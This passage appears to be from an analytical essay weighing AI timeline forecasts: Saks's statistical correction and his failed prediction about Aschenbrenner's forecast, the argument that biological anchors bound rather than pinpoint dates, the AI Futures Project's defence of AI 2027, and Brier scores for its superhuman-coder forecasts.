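Saks, who builds algorithmic trading systems, proposes a statistical correction in the same self-published book. His "Deflated Capability Forecast" adapts a method that investors use to discount a strategy's past returns for the number of strategies they tried. It widens a forecast's range according to how many versions of the model the forecaster may have tried. But nobody knows that number for most AI forecasts, and the method assumes a series of independent results, which progress in AI is not. Before doing any calculations,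 Saks publicly predicted that his method would widen the range of one prominent forecast, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, which would stretch a ten-year range to just under thirteen years. Saks reports the failure prominently and blames his own intuition, not the method. He may be right, but there is no evidence yet from outcomes that the wider ranges are better calibrated than the original ones.

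### Are the models only meant to give bounds?

Forecasters answer much of this criticism by saying that such models are not supposed to pick out a year. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, made this point in the title of a 2021 post, *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*. On this view, it matters little that Cotra's six estimates are rough. If the computing required becomes affordable within the century even on very demanding estimates, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is further away than that.

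Using the model to bound the date is better than quoting 2052, and a wide range can hold despite large errors in the inputs. But the late end of the range assumes that enough computing, with algorithms that keep improving, will produce transformative AI. If some other obstacle matters more, the date could be later than all six estimates. The 2020 version partly allowed for this by leaving a 20 percent chance that transformative AI would come after 2100 or never.

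The AI Futures Project defends its model in a similar way. It compares AI 2027 to a war game about Taiwan, which can help an army prepare even though no real war would follow the script. It also argues that people have to make decisions that depend on when AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal had already argued that a shaky model can make people overconfident, and that they would do better with plans that work under a wide range of outcomes. The team says it agrees about making such plans, and that they should cover the case where AI arrives soon.

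People could test whether the model improves on intuition if forecasters recorded their probabilities before and after using it. The team has at least published probabilities that can be scored soon. If there is no superhuman coder by the end of 2027, the original forecast of 55 percent will get a Brier score of 0.30, and the corrected forecast of 30 percent will get a better score of 0.09. If there is one, the scores will be 0.20 and 0.49, so the original forecast will do better despite its errors.
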